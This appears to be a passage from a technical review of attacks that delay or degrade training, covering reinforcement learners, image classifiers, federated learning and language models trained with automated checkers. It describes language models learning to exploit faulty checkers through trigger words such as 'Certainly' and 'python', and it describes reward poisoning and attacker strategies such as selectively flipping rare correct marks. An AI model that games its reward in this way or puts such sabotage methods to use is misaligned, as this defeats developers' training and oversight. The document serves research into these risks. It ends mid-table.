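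The repair, which has a sound proof, is to add the current Φₜ(s, a) back whenever the agent compares actions. With it, the agent found the best policy despite bad advice. But when the advice was good, the agent learned more slowly than one with no advice. The learned potential for a recommended action keeps falling as the advice comes in, so the agent adds back a more negative amount than went into the earlier shaping rewards, which counts against the recommended action.

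Policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES) leaves the rewards unchanged. The agent learns the true values in one table and the value of following the advice in another, and it chooses actions using the first plus a weighted share of the second. The weight on the advice starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode, reaching zero after about C episodes. With bad advice, the agent recovered and found the shortest route. With good advice, it learned faster than it did without advice.

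This recovery depended on knowing which adviser was good and which was bad. Behboudian and colleagues tried four values of C and kept the best for each adviser, which was 5 for the bad one and 50 for the good one. An owner who can't tell them apart has to pick one value for both. A large C lets the agent use good advice for longer but also gives a bad adviser more episodes to mislead it. The owner still limits how long the advice lasts, whereas an attacker who alters the rewards directly can continue for as long as the attack budget allows.

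### What would limit such an attacker

An attacker who uses potentials can keep the best policy the same by knowing only the discount factor, the agent's moves and which states end an episode. To slow learning, the attacker must also know roughly where the goal is, because a potential meant to mislead the agent may help it instead, as the rightward one did at first. Even designers find potentials hard to judge. Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the obvious approach of giving high potential only to subgoals along the way does not work well.

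A computer can search for potentials instead. In *EvIL*, Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) evolved potentials by trying random variations and keeping those that let a fresh agent learn fastest. These did better than potentials taken from a well-trained agent's value estimates. The paper suggests that those estimates are accurate only in states that good policies visit, while shaping matters most in the states a beginner visits. An attacker could reverse the objective to search for the potential that slows learning most. By the same reasoning, that potential should distort rewards in the states a beginner sees first. No one appears to have tried this, and the attacker would need to train many agents on a copy of the task.

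Optimistic exploration forces the attacker to make much larger changes to the rewards. Suppose the owner of the corridor agent starts every entry at 1. The first visit to the dead end drops the entry for going left to 0, and the agent then goes right. To make the agent prefer the dead end again after one try of each direction, the attacker must lower its starting estimate for cell 3 below zero, which takes a potential below −1. At least one of the two rewards in cell 2 must then change by more than 0.45, nearly half the value of the goal, whereas a change of 0.008 was more than enough against an agent that starts from zero.

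Changes that large are easy to see in a corridor where only the goal should give a reward. They may be harder to see in a task with noisy rewards in every state. The discounted shaping rewards in an episode always add up to −Φ of the starting state, which is 0 in the backwards corridor. On the direct route to the goal, for example, the discounted values are −0.9, −0.72 and 1.62. Each episode's discounted return in this corridor is therefore the same as it would be from the environment's rewards alone, so an owner has to look at individual steps to notice the tampering.

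The exact equivalence between reward shaping with a potential Φ and changing the starting values holds for agents that store their values in a table. An agent that uses a neural network can't simply add Φ(s) to its starting estimates, and changing its estimate for one state also changes its estimates for others.

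## Which attacks that slow training have been demonstrated?

*Adversarial Cheap Talk* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker can hold back a reinforcement learner without changing its rewards, by exploiting the spillover between states in a neural network. Most other experiments on slowing training have used supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples, such as photographs marked with what they show. A supervised model doesn't choose its next examples, so an attacker can't slow it by disrupting its exploration and has to interfere with the data, the starting weights or the updates.

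### Messages the agent could ignore

The attacker in *Adversarial Cheap Talk* can only attach a message, a few extra numbers, to each observation the agent receives. The message depends only on the current state, through a rule that stays fixed throughout training. The agent still sees the true state, and the messages don't affect its rewards or where its actions lead, so it would lose nothing by ignoring them. The attacker can't see the agent's actions or weights. Lu and colleagues compare the attack to placing an interactive billboard in the background of the data that self-driving cars learn from.

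The messages have no effect on an agent that learns with a table. The table has a separate row for each combination of state and message. Suppose the attacker of the five-cell corridor attaches "red" to cell 2 and "blue" to cells 3 and 4. The agent then uses only the rows for red 2, blue 3 and blue 4. Updating one row doesn't change the others, so the agent learns in red 2 exactly what it would have learned in cell 2 without a message. A different set of messages would only change which rows the agent uses. The proof is by induction, like Wiewiora's, and assumes that all the rows for a given state start with the same values.

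Lu and colleagues also prove that a learner guaranteed to find the best policy in any MDP will still find it with the messages attached, whether or not it uses a table. This is because a state together with its message is a more detailed state, and the task is still an MDP with the same rewards. The proof doesn't cover how long learning takes. They note that an attacker could still slow convergence significantly, but they don't calculate by how much.

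With a neural network, the message can affect how an update for one state changes the network's output for another. If two states need different actions but the network treats them as similar, learning the right action in one can undo what the network has learned about the other. Lu and colleagues found signs of this interference. They divided agents' experience into ten parts, from the start of an episode to the end, and compared the weight updates computed from each part. Under attack, the updates from early steps conflicted with those from late steps. When they trained the messages to help the agent, the updates tended to agree.

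To find a harmful rule, the attacker practices on other agents. It tries many small variations of a network that writes the messages, trains new agents from scratch with each one, and moves toward the variations that led to the lowest average reward over all of training. For Cartpole, a simple task in which the agent balances a pole on a cart, this took about 8.4 million practice agents. Training them all took two hours on four graphics processors because the simulation is so small. The same search would take far more computation for a task in which training a single agent takes days.

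Lu and colleagues tested the finished rules on new agents in Cartpole, two other control tasks and a simplified version of the video game Breakout. The agents did much worse than others that received only zeros or the messages of an untrained network. But the experiments don't show whether the attack delayed the agents or permanently damaged them. Average reward over training falls in both cases, the messages continued until the end, and training stopped after a fixed number of update rounds, from 32 in Cartpole to 1,024 in Breakout. The convergence proof doesn't settle the question either, because the agents learned with PPO, a popular method for training neural networks by reinforcement that isn't generally guaranteed to find the best policy.

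Lu and colleagues also tried an attacker that kept changing its messages while the agent learned. This attacker had more freedom, since it could send random messages and train against the agent directly, but the agent eventually learned to ignore it. They think it failed because it didn't plan for how the agent's policy would develop over the whole run. So an agent can overcome some attacks of this kind while they are still going on, but nobody has shown that it can overcome the stronger attack.

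The same channel can be used for a steering attack. In another experiment, messages during training planted a hidden response in the agent, and the attacker later used it to make a robot arm reach for a different target. Delay can also be a step toward a wrong final choice, as in a student paper by Li and Yablon from MIT's PRIMES program.

### Changing the order of the data

One of the data-ordering attacks described earlier has the stated goal of delaying training. Shumailov and colleagues call it an availability attack, which they define as one that increases the time and effort needed to train a model, and they say it can do so without disrupting the overall learning procedure.

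Neural networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent. The model looks at a small batch of examples, works out which change to its weights would most quickly reduce its error on that batch, and takes a small step in that direction. To show where the order comes in, Shumailov and colleagues expand the effect of one epoch, here a full pass through the data in N batches:

θ_end = θ_start − η Σⱼ gⱼ + η² Σⱼ Σ_{k<j} Hⱼgₖ + …

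Here θ stands for the weights, η is the step size, gⱼ is the gradient for batch j (the direction in which its error rises fastest), and Hⱼ describes how that gradient changes as the weights move. The first sum is the same in any order, but the second depends on the order because it pairs each batch with the ones before it. The second sum is multiplied by η², so order matters more when the steps are large. Consistent with this, Shumailov and colleagues found that their attacks need a sufficiently large step size.

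The attacker can't see the model. It trains a smaller model on the same data and uses the smaller model's errors to decide the order of the training data. It can rearrange whole batches or regroup the individual examples, for example so that some batches are all easy and others all hard. Regrouping does more harm because these batches are poor samples of the whole dataset.

When the attack continued throughout training, regrouping almost completely stopped the model from learning. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, a normally trained model classified 90.5% of new images correctly. Attacked models peaked at between 26% and 31% in the first epoch, while the attacker was still only observing the data, and then did little better than guessing.

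Rearranging whole batches lowered the score to 78–80%, but the order may not explain most of this drop. In that test, the batches and the random cropping and rotation of each image stayed the same in every epoch. When the researchers drew new batches every epoch and then rearranged them, the score was 89–90%, close to normal. The models that saw the same batches repeatedly got more than 99% of their training images right, so they had probably memorized them.

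In a separate experiment, Shumailov and colleagues attacked only the tenth epoch and left the data in random order before and after. The most damaging version, in which each batch contained a single category, erased much of the model's progress, and its effects lasted more than 90 epochs. Another version, which sorted the batches from low error to high, still left accuracy 3% lower at epoch 100.

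That is more than losing ten epochs' progress would explain. A model that started again after epoch 10 should be, at epoch 100, about where an undisturbed model was at epoch 90, when improvement is normally slow, so the gap should be small. The attack may have left the weights in a worse position than a fresh start would have. But training ended while the gap was still open, so the experiment doesn't show whether the loss is permanent.

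The paper's theory suggests that in simpler problems the harm would fade once the attack stopped. For a class of problems with a single best solution, Shumailov and colleagues bound the remaining gradient, which is zero at the solution. A biased data order adds a term to this bound, averaged over all the steps so far. If the attacker stops, this average shrinks as ordinary steps accumulate, so a brief attack only delays training. However, they use the bound to design attacks, not to study recovery, and neural networks don't satisfy its assumptions. If the attacker continues, even a simple model can fail to settle. In one test, a two-parameter model fitting a straight line to points kept circling the right answer without reaching it.

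### Neurons that stop learning

Other attacks of this kind try to disable part of the network. Many networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If a unit's input is negative for every example, the unit always outputs zero, and gradient descent can't adjust its incoming weights. Researchers call such a unit dead. It may revive if the layers before it change, but often it doesn't.

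In *On the security relevance of weights in deep learning*, Grosse, Trost and colleagues (2019) attacked a network before training began. They rearranged the random starting weights without changing any of their values, so the usual statistics looked normal. They gave the low values to some units in one layer, so those units rarely became active. In the next layer, they gave the low values to the connections from the units that were still active, which silenced that layer too.

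The effect is strong because a unit adds up many inputs. For example, a unit might have 100 independent, positive inputs whose standard deviation equals their mean, and weights drawn only from the lower half of a bell curve centered on zero. By Grosse and colleagues' formula, the mean of its total input is then about 6.8 standard deviations below zero, so the unit is almost never active. The formula hardly depends on the data, and the attacker doesn't need to see them.

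In its full form, the attack makes training impossible, which the owner would notice at once, so the attacker leaves some units working. The stated goal is to reduce accuracy drastically or to increase training time. The main results show reduced accuracy. The network reaches at most 50% on MNIST's handwritten digits, where it normally gets more than 98% right, and at most 50% instead of 65% on CIFAR. A network with few working units can represent less, however long it trains, so the attack seems to cause lasting damage rather than delay.

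Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Neurons Die*, tried to push a network toward a similar state using only the order of its training data. Their attacker knows the model and the data, and chooses which MNIST digits the model sees first. It picks them one at a time, each time choosing the digit that leaves the sum of the weights in one layer lowest. The remaining digits follow, and no image or label changes. With 100 chosen digits out of 60,000, accuracy developed as follows:

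| Epoch | Normal order | 100 chosen digits first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.96% | 92.06% | 0.90 |
| 2 | 95.45% | 93.82% | 1.63 |
| 3 | 95.35% | 94.42% | 0.93 |
| 4 | 95.62% | 94.85% | 0.77 |
| 5 | 95.93% | 95.04% | 0.89 |

The attacked model improved in every epoch, but more slowly than the normal model. It passed 95% in the fifth epoch and the normal model in the second, a slowdown factor of 2.5. At a threshold of 94%, the factor is only 1.5. The gap between the models stayed about the same over the last three epochs, and training stopped there, so these figures fit a delay or a slightly lower ceiling equally well.

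These results may also be due in large part to chance. Li and colleagues ran each test once, and a model that saw 50 chosen digits first ended with a higher score than one that saw 20. They report accuracy but not the number of dead units, so it isn't clear that the attack worked in the way they intended.

Li and colleagues then generated 200 false images, labeled as a single digit and designed to have the same effect on the weights as training in the damaged state. They mixed these into the training data of a new model. Although this model started from its own random weights and saw its data in random order, its accuracy in most tests was only 86% to 88% after five epochs, compared with about 96% normally.

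Some of the models recovered. With 2,000 false images from all ten digits, accuracy started near 85% and was back to about normal by the third epoch with one version of the attack and by the fourth with another. With false images labeled 6, in the second version, accuracy stayed at 86% or 87% for four epochs and then rose to about 94% or 95%. These are clear examples of delay, since the models caught up or nearly did while the false images were still in the data. The other models might have recovered later, and Li and colleagues say five epochs are too few to rule this out.

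The size of the loss suggests that the affected models may have never recognized one of the digits. Each digit makes up about a tenth of the test images, so missing one entirely would lose a model about ten points. That would also explain why some models recovered so suddenly. This is a guess, and checking it would require the scores for individual digits.

### Examples that take longer to learn

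*Energy-Latency Attacks* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) surveys about 25 attacks of the energy-latency kind mentioned earlier. Six of them interfere with training, but five do so to make the finished model less efficient. The survey marks only the remaining one as an attempt to increase the time and cost of training. It describes that attack's method but not its results, which are in Chen and Li (2023), *Stealthy Energy Consumption-oriented Attacks on Training Stage in Deep Learning*.

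Chen and Li imagine a small company that pays a cloud provider to train a model on data from a third party. The attacker can alter some of the images before training but doesn't know the training settings. The alterations are small, and the labels stay correct. The attacker alters each image to make it hard to classify, so that a model the attacker has trained still gives the right answer but is only a little more confident in it than in the nine wrong ones. Chen and Li expected a model trained on such images to need more epochs but end up no less accurate. This is a slowing attack in the sense used here, and they judged it by both the number of epochs and the final accuracy.

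They thought earlier methods were impractical because bad starting weights cause an obvious loss of accuracy, and because most training programs shuffle the data, which would undo a harmful order. The second objection assumes that the attacker doesn't control the shuffling, but Shumailov and colleagues' attacker may have taken over the software that does it.

Chen and Li altered 2%, 10% or 18% of the images and tried two rules for ending training. Under the first, training stops when accuracy hasn't improved for a set number of epochs, usually 40 or 60. In the main tests, the attack changed the length of training by anything from 5% fewer epochs to 50% more. The second rule stops training when the model reaches a target accuracy, which makes the number of epochs a time to threshold. For ResNet-50, a widely used image network, with 18% of the CIFAR-10 images altered, the results were:

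| Target accuracy | Epochs, normal data | Epochs, altered data | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 12 | 15 | +25% |
| 87% | 16 | 15 | −6% |
| 88% | 16 | 22 | +38% |
| 89% | 16 | 30 | +88% |
| 90% | 26 | 44 | +69% |
| 91% | 38 | 54 | +42% |
| 92% | 56 | 83 | +48% |
| 93% | 101 | 123 | +22% |

(Chen and Li give only the percentages. The epochs are the smallest whole numbers that fit all their results for this network.)

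The paper's headline figure, an increase in training costs of as much as 88%, is for a target of 89% and is probably partly due to luck. The normal model went from below 87% to at least 89% in a single epoch, its sixteenth, while the attacked model took 15 epochs to make the same gain. The attacked model actually reached 87% slightly sooner. At most other targets the increase was between 22% and 69%. Chen and Li report a single figure for each setting, so the variation between runs is unknown. With only 2% of the images altered, the results were mixed.

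The largest delays appeared on a different set of images, photographs of house numbers. With 18% of them altered, a smaller network reached 93% accuracy after 18 epochs instead of 19 (a slowdown factor of about 0.9), but needed 247 epochs instead of 23 to reach 94% (a factor of almost 11). The normal model's final accuracy was only 94.36%, so an attack that lowered it by a few tenths of a point could put 94% almost out of reach. A long delay in reaching a target near the model's maximum accuracy may therefore reflect a small permanent loss of accuracy.

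Final accuracy fell slightly as the attacker altered more images. In one set of tests with ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, it fell from 95.0% with 2% of images altered to 94.3% with 18% altered. Chen and Li put the loss at no more than 1%. Of the experiments designed to waste training time, this one comes closest to showing a delay with the final result unchanged, although the size of the delay is uncertain and Chen and Li don't know exactly why it happens. They measured the delay in epochs, not electricity, so the result shows slower learning rather than slower computation.

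### Participants who contribute nothing

In federated learning, several participants train one model without sharing their data. In each round, a server sends out the current model, each participant trains it on its own data and returns the result, and the server averages the returned models. The server gives more weight to models from participants that report having more data.

Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi (2021), in *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning*, study participants who have no data but want the finished model. The simplest free-rider sends the model back unchanged. A server could easily notice this, so others add a little random noise to look like real training. Free-riders slow learning unintentionally, since they are waiting for the model too.

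The reason is simple arithmetic. If free-riders claim a share q of all the data, the server computes

new model = (1 − q) × (average of the honest results) + q × (old model)

so a fraction q of every new model is just the old one. Suppose that honest training alone would leave a fraction r of the distance to the final model after each round. With free-riders, the fraction left is q + (1 − q)r. If r is 0.9, covering 99% of the distance takes 44 rounds without free-riders, 90 if they claim half the data and 459 if they claim 90% of it. When each round makes only a little progress, the slowdown factor is about 1/(1 − q).

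The slowdown can be greater if honest participants train more in each round. If they all share the same best model and reach it in every round, training needs only one round without free-riders, but takes 44 rounds to cover 99% of the distance to that model when free-riders claim 90% of the data.

Fraboni and colleagues prove that the model still converges, on average, to the one the honest participants would have trained alone. Their proof treats the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) as a simple bowl shape near its minimum. The free-riders make the final model vary more around this average, but the extra variation disappears if the noise in the honest updates and the free-riders' noise both fade over time. So in theory the attack only delays training, and the model can still converge while the attack continues.

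The experiments used five honest participants and up to 45 free-riders. In one task, the model learned to predict the next character in Shakespeare's works. When free-riders claimed half the data, the loss fell slightly more slowly than normal but converged within the planned number of rounds, which shows both the delay and the recovery. When they claimed 90%, convergence was so slow that the model could not reach the best loss in a reasonable number of rounds. That run supports the predicted slowdown but ended too early to confirm that the model would have caught up.

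Even then, the final model's accuracy was within the range that Fraboni and colleagues saw in 30 runs without free-riders. In this task, accuracy reaches its final level early in normal training, while the loss keeps falling. Someone who checked only the final accuracy would have seen almost no effect, although the loss showed that training was far from finished.

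## Do corrupted rewards slow the training of a language model or change what it learns?

Many developers now train language models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, in which a program grades the model's answers. The program may compare the model's answer to a math problem with an answer key, or run the model's code on a set of tests. Answers that pass get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0.

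These checkers make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes checkers that may reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2", tests that pass wrong programs, and language-model judges that will approve an answer consisting only of a colon. Researchers disagree about whether such mistakes only delay training or leave the model permanently worse. Almost none of this work involves an attacker, so applying it to deliberate tampering is an inference.

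### How GRPO learns from marks

The usual training algorithm is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, for example eight. Each answer then gets an advantage:

A = (its reward − the group's average reward) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The algorithm changes the model's weights to make answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. If two of eight answers pass, each of those two has an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others −0.58. If all eight get the same mark, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Some versions add a KL penalty, which grows as the model's answers drift from those of the original model.

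### Youden's index and the share of wrong answers

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, give the clearest argument that errors only cause delay. They describe a checker by two error rates. The false-positive rate δFP is the chance that a wrong answer passes, and the false-negative rate δFN is the chance that a right answer fails. Youden's index combines them:

J = 1 − δFN − δFP

It is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for one that does no better than a coin toss, and negative for one that passes wrong answers more often than right ones.

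Let p be the share of the model's answers to a problem that are wrong. Right answers pass with probability 1 − δFN and wrong ones with probability δFP, so their average rewards differ by J. GRPO divides by the standard deviation σ, so their average advantages differ by J/σ. In the simplest version of the model, training adjusts the log-odds of a wrong answer, log(p/(1 − p)). An average step lowers the log-odds by η p(1 − p) J/σ, where η is the step size, and p itself changes by p(1 − p) times as much. Together these give

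dp/dt = −η · (J/σ(p)) · [p(1 − p)]²

where t counts training steps. The standard deviation also depends on p: σ² = q(1 − q), where q = 1 − δFN − Jp is the share of answers that pass.

Everything on the right except J is positive (or zero if p is exactly 0 or 1), so the sign of J determines which way p moves. If J is positive, p falls toward 0 however noisy the checker is, which Rad and colleagues summarize as "rate, not fate". If J is zero, p has no tendency to move. If J is negative, p rises toward 1 and the model unlearns what it knew.

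The equation assumes small steps and very large groups. It also assumes that the model occasionally gets the problem right, because a model that starts at p = 1 stays there.

### How the delay grows with the accuracy demanded

Rad and colleagues offer a rule of thumb: at J = 0.5, training needs about twice as many steps. Their own formulas for late training imply much longer delays. Suppose both error rates are 0.2, so that J = 0.6. As p gets close to zero, σ approaches √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4, and the equation gives

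- p ≈ 4/(η²t²) with a perfect checker
- p ≈ 0.4/(0.6ηt) ≈ 0.667/(ηt) with the noisy one

The first falls as 1/t² and the second only as 1/t, so the slowdown factor keeps growing. If the checker makes only false positives, p ≈ 4/(η²Jt²). This still falls as 1/t², so the slowdown factor stays at 1/√J. The table includes such a checker with δFP = 0.4, which also has J = 0.6.

| Wrong answers remaining | Steps, perfect checker | Steps, both error rates 0.2 | Slowdown factor | Steps, false positives only | Slowdown factor |
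|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20/η | 67/η | 3.3 | 26/η | 1.3 |
| 0.01% | 200/η | 6,667/η | 33 | 258/η | 1.3 |

These approximations assume small p, but they are good. Solving the full equation from p = 0.5 gives 19.7/η and about 75/η for the first row.

The difference comes from GRPO's division by σ. With a perfect checker, nearly every answer passes late in training, so σ is tiny and dividing by it magnifies the few informative marks. With false negatives, a fifth of the right answers still fail, so σ stays at 0.4 and the division no longer magnifies those marks. At p = 0.5 the noisy checker slows learning by a factor of only 1.7, so an estimate of the delay made early in a run would be far too low.

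With a KL penalty, checker errors change the outcome as well as the speed, even in this theory, so training for longer doesn't make up for them. The penalty pulls p back toward its starting value, and training settles where this pull balances the push from the rewards, which is weaker when the checker is noisier. If the model starts at p = 0.5 and η is ten times the strength of the penalty, training settles at about 7% wrong answers with a perfect checker and about 15% when both error rates are 0.2.

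### The coding experiment

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to solve Python problems. They used 10,239 problems for training and 594 others for validation. Training used groups of eight answers and no KL penalty. They flipped the checker's verdicts at random to produce chosen error rates, and ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps per run. Accuracy is the share of validation problems that the model solves on its first attempt.

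| J | False positives | False negatives | Final accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |

The direction of learning changed at J = 0, as predicted. All the runs with positive J improved during training, which fits a delay, but none of the noisy ones had reached 20.8% when training stopped. Rad and colleagues say they "remain agnostic" about whether the noisy runs would have caught up.

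At J = 0.3, false positives alone did more harm than false negatives alone. The full equation predicts this result, but the late-time formulas, which Rad and colleagues say it supports, predict the opposite. The model starts with about 87% of its answers wrong. If the checker also rejects most of the right ones, few answers pass, σ is small, and each pass has a large effect on the update. Accuracy should therefore rise 2.3 times as fast at first with false negatives alone as with false positives alone, or about 1.25 times as fast if groups have only eight answers. The two kinds of error do equal harm when half the answers are wrong (p = 0.5), and false positives do less harm only when p is lower than that.

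The equation does much worse at predicting speed. Applied to a single problem at the model's average accuracy, it implies that falling to 0.16% at J = −0.1 should take roughly 2,000 times as many steps as climbing to 20.8% at J = 1, but both happened within the same 1,410 steps. This may be partly because the average covers both easy and hard problems, and because training on one problem affects the others. Rad and colleagues suggest another cause, which is that a failing model may write answers that run past the length limit. These answers get zero reward even when they are on the right track, which would push J down further.

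### Errors that a model can learn to exploit

In the theory, every wrong answer has the same chance of passing, but real checkers and attackers can favor particular wrong answers. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two situations in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B with checkers that made errors according to a chosen rule, and tracked true accuracy separately.

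Random errors mostly delayed training, as Rad and colleagues would expect, and so did systematic false negatives. One checker rejected every correct answer that contained a common formatting mark. The models stopped using the mark and then learned normally. An extreme version rejected every answer written in English, which at first was nearly all of them. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo filled its answers with repeated English words, which caused the language-detection program to misclassify them. Both models then improved, after a longer delay.

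Systematic false positives were far more damaging. When the checker passed any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models learned to open with it and their accuracy stalled. When the word was "python", accuracy collapsed because the models began writing code and inventing its output. Gupta and Joshi report final scores of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for a correct checker.

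The collapse shows that the sign of J doesn't always determine the outcome. These checkers never failed a right answer, so J was 1 − δFP, which can't be negative. In the equation, p falls when J is positive. But the equation gives every wrong answer the same average reward, whereas here a wrong answer with the magic word earned as much as a right one. The reward therefore didn't favor the right answer over that wrong one, which was easier to produce.

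To predict which phrases are dangerous, Egashira and colleagues measured the average advantage, under a correct checker, of the answers containing each phrase. Phrases that the model already used often and that tended to appear in wrong answers led to collapse, while those that tended to appear in right answers led to a plateau. Rare phrases that tended to appear in wrong answers faded before the model could exploit them. The checker's overall error rate predicted the outcome poorly. A checker that passed any answer within a certain distance of the true one caused a plateau. Halving that range, so that only errors on one side passed, reduced the checker's mistakes at the start of training but made the results worse, especially for OLMo.

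A plateau of this kind isn't necessarily permanent. When a correct checker marked the answers on one step in ten, the plateaus mostly turned into delays. The models kept using the trigger, so the faulty checker passed every answer and gave them no signal to learn from, but they still learned arithmetic from the steps with the correct checker. With the "python" trigger, using a correct checker on one step in ten only slightly slowed the collapse, and preventing it required one on every second step.

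*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) explains why a model that exploits a checker's errors tends to exploit them more as training continues. The paper assumes a checker that passes all right answers and some wrong ones, and tracks the share of passing answers that are wrong. As that share grows, wrong answers contribute more to each update, which tends to increase the share further. Under the paper's idealized training rule, recorded reward never falls, even while true accuracy is falling.

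An attacker who wants the model to end up worse would therefore add false positives that the model can learn to trigger. An attacker who only wants to delay learning would do better to mark right answers wrong, and would need to do this to very few of them. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in a hundred attempts. With groups of eight attempts, about 8% of groups contain a right answer, and the model learns only from those groups. If the attacker marks these rare successes wrong, every group gets eight zeros and the model learns nothing from the problem, although only 1% of the marks are wrong. Random errors at a rate of 1% would hardly matter. If the tampering stops, the attack has caused only a delay, as when the attacker hides the goal's reward in the five-cell corridor, provided that training on other problems hasn't made the rare successes disappear.

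Choosing which labels to flip also helps an attacker who wants particular behavior. In *RLHFPoison* (2023), which covers training on people's preferences between pairs of answers, a model gave longer answers when the flipped labels were selected than when they were random. The model's safety score, measured with an untampered reward, even rose slightly.

### Experiments that agree and disagree

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) report some of the more favorable results for the view that corrupted rewards slow training without changing what the model learns. They trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and, with a given probability, reversed the test results of a whole group of answers at once. At error rates up to 20%, the average score late in training was within one percentage point of the 0.890 reached without errors. It was two points below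 that at 30% and substantially lower at 40%. These estimates are quite uncertain. At a 20% error rate, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Reversing the rewards of a whole group is a mild error. It exactly reverses every advantage, so on average the model still receives 1 − 2p times the correct signal, where p is now the error rate. At 30% that is 0.4 of the signal, which should slow training without changing its direction. A group in which every answer is wrong still gives no training signal, since all its rewards change together. If each answer's reward is instead reversed independently at a rate of 10%, such a group has a 57% chance of at least one false pass, and GRPO then pushes the model toward a wrong answer. In the experiment, reversing individual answers at 10% lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, while reversing whole groups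 lowered it only to 0.891. Each of these settings had between two and six runs.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether code would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. With the smaller judge, the score then declined while the judge's ratings kept rising, which looks more like exploitation of the judge than delayed learning.

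Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, most sharply dispute earlier work reporting that a model could learn math almost as well from an entirely wrong answer key as from a correct one. They rechecked the wrong key and found that at least 16% of its answers were right. After they removed those, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9 points lower on a standard set of math problems than it did with a correct key. The loss grew steadily from 1.5 points when 10% of the key was wrong to 9.8 when all of it was. They trained for three epochs and saw no further improvement after that, so the loss doesn't look like a delay that more training would have fixed. In a separate test with database queries, human errors in the original answer key lowered models' scores by 5 to 12 points.

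The theory is consistent with part of this result. When the answer key is wrong on a problem, every right answer fails and the same wrong answer always passes, so J on that problem is negative or zero. A key with 50% errors is then a mixture of problems that teach the model and problems that mislead it, unlike a checker that errs at random on all of them. But when Zhu and Kang filled the key with random numbers, the model would almost never have produced the number in the key, so J should have been close to zero and the theory predicts little change. Instead, accuracy fell 7 to 28 points below that of the untrained model.

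The damage from a wrong answer key also depends on the model. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) replaced part of the key with each model's most common wrong answers. Most models were little affected when 30% of the key was wrong. On math and science, Qwen models kept most of their gains at 70%, while Llama models got worse at 50% and above. On math, Llama's recorded reward rose almost as fast with wrong keys as with right ones, which suggests that it was memorizing answers. Someone monitoring only that reward would have noticed neither slower training nor worse performance.

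*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (2026) tested whether more computation makes up for errors in the rewards. Two smaller Qwen models were trained on school math problems with random reward errors, and the accuracy gap between training with and without errors persisted even with much more computation. However, the extra computation went into more answers per problem, not more training steps. In Rad and colleagues' theory, more answers per problem mainly reduce random fluctuation, so this result doesn't show what longer training would do. False negatives did more harm than false positives, the reverse of the coding experiment. The equation would explain this if the models were already solving more than half of the problems.

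Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the structure of errors matters more than their rate. They write that random errors mostly slow learning but also lower the final accuracy if the training budget is fixed or there is a KL penalty. In one study they cite, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a math test after training with the marks reversed on 40% of problems, compared with 75.9% after training with correct marks. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed, although J was 0.4 and the theory therefore predicts only a delay.

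### Accurate scores that barely differ

A reward can also slow training even if it ranks every answer correctly. When no program can check an answer, developers often use a reward model, a second network trained on people's preferences to score each answer. They usually judge it by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model with perfect accuracy can make training arbitrarily slow.

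Training speed depends on the reward variance, which is the spread of the scores over the answers that the language model is likely to give. Training adjusts the weights in the direction that raises the average score fastest. If all the likely answers score nearly the same, shifting probability between them hardly changes the average, and the objective is almost flat. A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still give the likely ones nearly equal scores, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores.

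A flat starting point isn't enough for the proof, since training might soon reach steeper ground. Razin and colleagues show that when the variance is low, the higher derivatives of the objective are small too, so the slope can't increase quickly. The time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount is then at least on the order of

(average reward variance at the start)^(−1/3)

Dividing all differences between scores by 1,000 divides the variance by a million and raises this bound a hundredfold. The real delay can be longer. Without a KL penalty, the same change makes every step of idealized training exactly 1,000 times smaller, so training takes 1,000 times as long to follow the same path.

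A second theorem compares a perfectly accurate reward model with one that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly but scores one good answer much higher than the rest. The inaccurate model can teach faster if the language model has some chance of giving that good answer. This result covers only a simplified language model with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer. A third theorem shows that the same reward model can teach one language model quickly and another arbitrarily slowly, because the two tend to give different answers.

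In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, for six epochs. They used an existing reward model as a stand-in for the true reward, and compared it with five imperfect reward models and with a version of itself that kept every ranking but moved the scores closer together. They first put all the rewards on a common scale so that the comparison didn't depend on units.

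| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
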